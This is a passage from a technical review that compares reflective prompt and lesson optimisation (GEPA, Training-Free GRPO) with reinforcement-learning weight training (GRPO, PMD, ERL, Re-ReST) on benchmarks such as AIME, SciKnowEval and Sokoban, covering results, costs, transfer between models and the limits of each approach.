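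GRPO also learned from only a single number per attempt, while GEPA could read the evaluator's explanation as well. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), such comparisons tend to mix up which behaviours a method can produce, how efficiently it finds them, and how much information its feedback contains. GEPA's lead could come entirely from richer feedback, which some forms of weight training can use too.

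In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward, so the program kept prompts that lowered the score. The new prompts could include irrelevant facts but had to leave the task intact. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mainly because the model ended most answers with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number. Reversing the reward therefore reverses the direction of the search, although the program's selection of prompts could produce this result alone, as in OPRO.

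### Later tests of GEPA

Later results for GEPA vary. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 250 competition mathematics problems from 85.2 to 90.8 per cent. It also cut the average response time by 30 per cent, so a better prompt doesn't have to slow the model down. Writing prompts by hand raised accuracy by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. GEPA's result comes from a single optimisation run, and another run might find a worse prompt.

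By contrast, *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that GEPA found no instruction better than the original after about 8,000 evaluations. The instruction was meant to make Qwen3-8B approve of users' actions in the same cases as human respondents. The budget covered at most eight full passes over the 1,000 validation prompts, so the search may have been too short. Vassilyev and colleagues also found that GEPA made one of their agents worse on AppWorld.

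*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 study by Chang and Chen in which a simpler prompt search gave competitive results and GRPO did better on some tasks. GEPA's result therefore shows that reflection can beat GRPO with fewer attempts, but not that it usually does.

### Training-Free GRPO

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, kept GRPO's comparison within a group but replaced the weight update with text. The method maintains a list of lessons, which is empty at the start:

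1. The frozen model reads the current lessons and writes five answers to each training problem. A program scores them.
2. If some answers to a problem succeed and others fail, the model summarises each one, explains the difference and writes a short lesson. The lesson takes the place of the numerical advantage.
3. The model uses these lessons to add, change or delete entries in the list.
4. The next round starts with the updated list.

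Like GRPO, the method learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. Cai and colleagues ran it for three rounds on 100 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could run code. They then tested the lessons on problems from two years of AIME, running each problem 32 times.

| Version | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 80.0 | 67.9 |
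| Lessons written without any attempts | 79.8 | 67.3 |
| One answer per problem instead of five | 80.4 | 69.3 |
| Five answers, but no correct answers to score them | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Full method | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Most of the gain disappeared without the correct answers, or without other attempts to compare. This suggests that the reward influenced what the model wrote, unlike in the memory systems where corrupted lessons worked almost as well as the originals. But the largest gain, 5.4 points, amounts to fewer than two of the 30 problems in each competition, so it needs replication.

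The method also raised accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a benchmark of web searches, from 63.2 to 67.8 per cent. With a weaker model, QwQ-32B, accuracy on a sample of 51 questions fell from 27.5 to 25.5 per cent. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a capable model, but the fall is a difference of only one question.

### Cost and transfer

Cai and colleagues emphasise that the lessons cost about $18 to produce and led to higher scores than weight training that cost $10,000. But the two results come from different models, and DeepSeek already scored higher without any lessons, so comparing the gains is fairer. ReTool, the weight-training method in the table, uses PPO, another policy-gradient method.

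| Model and method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, weights trained with ReTool | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, written lessons | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, written lessons | $18 | 80.0 → 82.7 | 67.9 → 73.3 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models started at similar levels. Lessons were far cheaper per point gained, but training added about 37 points on AIME 2024, while lessons added 4. Someone with access to a much stronger frozen model may still do better using it than training a weaker one.

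Using lessons can cost more per problem than using a trained model. Cai and colleagues estimate about $0.02 per problem for DeepSeek with lessons and $0.005 for the trained model, if the trained model's hardware is always busy. At those prices, the trained model would make up for its higher learning cost after about 665,000 problems. DeepSeek's size probably explains much of the price difference, since the lessons add only some text to each call.

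Training can also damage other skills. After ReTool trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics, the model's score on WebWalkerQA fell from 31.9 to 18.3 per cent. Lessons about mathematics don't cause this problem if the program removes them before the model searches the web. DeepSeek did well in both areas, but it used a separate list of lessons for each, so the result doesn't show that lessons from one area help in the other.

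Text transfers between models, whereas a weight update fits only the model it was made for. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it to 65.2.

### Separating the text from the weights

*Procedural Memory Distillation* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison so far. Its method, PMD, uses a memory during training but produces a model that works without one.

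PMD builds on SDPO, a method in which one model acts as both student and teacher. The student answers a question. The teacher, which has the same weights, also sees extra information, such as the evaluator's feedback or a successful answer, and calculates the probability of each token in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In PMD, the teacher also reads a memory with three levels. The lowest stores past attempts at the same problem, the next stores strategies and lessons from those attempts, and the highest stores patterns that recur across similar problems. For a question x and an answer y, the training loss is

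sum over tokens of KL( π(· | x, y so far) ‖ π(· | x, memory, feedback, y so far) )

KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The second is a policy conditioned on text, as in a reflection loop. Training teaches the model to behave as if it were given that text, and as the model improves, its new attempts update the memory.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. Each of the first four columns covers one subject in SciKnowEval, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and shows the average accuracy over 16 answers per question. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and a program counts as correct only if it passes every unit test.

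| Score (%) | Biology | Chemistry | Physics | Materials | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.4 | 41.6 | 58.5 | 59.2 | 27.1 |
| Memory evolves, weights frozen | 34.3 | 49.8 | 60.9 | 70.8 | 35.9 |
| Memory frozen, weights trained | 44.6 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 47.5 |
| GRPO, no memory | 63.2 | 73.2 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
| SDPO, no stored memory | 63.6 | 80.6 | 72.8 | 80.4 | 47.9 |
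| PMD, memory and weights both evolve | 68.5 | 82.8 | 74.7 | 82.9 | 51.7 |

Liu and colleagues write that updating only the memory "barely improves performance", which is true in biology and physics but not in the other domains. In materials science, updating the memory did as well as GRPO, and in programming it raised the score by almost a third. Across the four sciences, it raised the score by an average of 6 points, while GRPO raised it by more than 21.

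In the row with a frozen memory, training the weights raised the chemistry score from 49.8 to 77.7 per cent. But SDPO did better still without any stored memory, so the frozen memory seems to have limited the gains from training. Liu and colleagues explain that the memory came from the untrained model and no longer suited the model as it improved.

The experiment also doesn't establish the limit of what text can achieve. Liu and colleagues tested only one way of writing and retrieving lessons, and they designed it to guide training. A method such as GEPA might have found better text for the frozen model.

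Memory entries from Qwen3-8B's attempts helped other models in the same family, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. With five entries in its context, the 4-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion-parameter model did without memory.

### Reflection as a source of training data

PMD uses reflection to improve the training signal. Other hybrids use it to produce better attempts, then train the model on them. An early example, *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024), builds on self-training, in which an agent attempts many tasks and then trains on its own successes. When an attempt fails, a second model, the reflector, receives the attempt and the environment's feedback and generates a corrected version. The agent also trains on the corrected versions that succeed.

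On the household tasks from ALFWorld, self-training raised the success rate of Llama-2-7B from 8.9 to 37.3 per cent, and the reflector's corrections added another 14.1 points. On HotpotQA, self-training raised Llama-2-13B from 20.0 to 27.6 per cent, and adding corrections raised it to 29.6. With 500 test questions, those last 2 points could be due to chance. Unlike Reflexion, the finished agent needed no feedback or retries on the test tasks.

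Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, put reflection inside the reinforcement learning itself. Their method, ERL, handles each training task as follows:

1. The model makes a first attempt and receives a reward and feedback.
2. If the reward is too low, the model writes a reflection, which can draw on earlier reflections that led to success.
3. The model tries again with the reflection in its context. The reflection receives the same reward as this second attempt.
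4. A policy-gradient update adjusts the model's weights according to the rewards for both attempts and the reflection.
5. If the second attempt succeeded, the model also trains to produce it from the original task alone, without the reflection.

Unlike Reflexion, step 4 gives each reflection the reward of the attempt that follows it, so the model can learn to write more useful reflections. After step 5, the improved behaviour no longer depends on the reflection text.

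Shi and colleagues compared ERL with ordinary GRPO on three tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto targets. The model received no rules for either game. To keep computation similar, the model made ten attempts per task under GRPO, and five first attempts and five second attempts under ERL.

| Final reward | GRPO | ERL | ERL without memory | ERL without reflection |
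|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

In the version without memory, the model still reflected on each failure but couldn't reuse old reflections. Removing memory made little difference except with Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake. With Olmo3-7B on Sokoban, the score was slightly higher without memory. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may store inaccurate reflections that cause errors in later ones.

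In the version without reflection, the model saw its full first attempt and a general instruction to do better. Every score was lower than with reflection, so the written diagnosis helped beyond the chance to retry. But with Qwen3-4B on Sokoban, the retry alone raised the score from GRPO's 0.06 to 0.59, which was most of the improvement, and reflection added the rest.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the same pattern in *Agent-Reflex*. They compared successful and failed attempts in 557 simulated environments with unreliable tools, and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from errors. They then had a model produce recoveries with the relevant rule in its context, and trained it on the successful ones with the rule deleted from the input, so that it would learn to recover without the rule.

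A prompt that works well isn't always useful for training. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to find prompts that help a model solve hard problems during reinforcement learning. Prompts written by a stronger model scored higher, but the trained model did not benefit more from them. The paper's explanation is that the benefit depends on whether the trained model can learn the behaviour that a prompt brings out.

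In these hybrids, reflection turns some failures into successes that the model would rarely have produced by itself, and gradient updates make the improved behaviour last after the reflection text is gone.

### How much either method can add

Text can't bring out behaviour that a frozen model is practically incapable of, and GRPO is also limited, because it learns nothing from a question unless at least one answer succeeds. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain a success. If a reflection raised that chance to 5 per cent, about a third of the groups would contain one. This may be why ERL helped so much on Sokoban, where GRPO had few successes to learn from.

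Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training by the share of problems they solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them when k was large. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, and narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

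*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion after training a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Both results could be right if short training mainly makes existing solutions more likely and longer training can build new ones from them.

The PMD experiments suggest that the narrowing also depends on the training method. In materials science, the best of the SDPO model's 16 answers was no more accurate than their majority vote, so the model had almost stopped producing alternatives. The PMD model solved 9 to 14 per cent more problems at least once than the SDPO model. But the questions are multiple-choice, and with four options, random guessing would find the right answer at least once in 16 tries about 99 per cent of the time, so a wider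 spread of answers is weak evidence of greater ability.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, training can still achieve much more than a prompt in practice, because a user usually wants one answer rather than the best of several hundred. On SciKnowEval's biology questions, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 32.4 to 63.2 per cent, while the evolving memory raised it to only 34.3 per cent.
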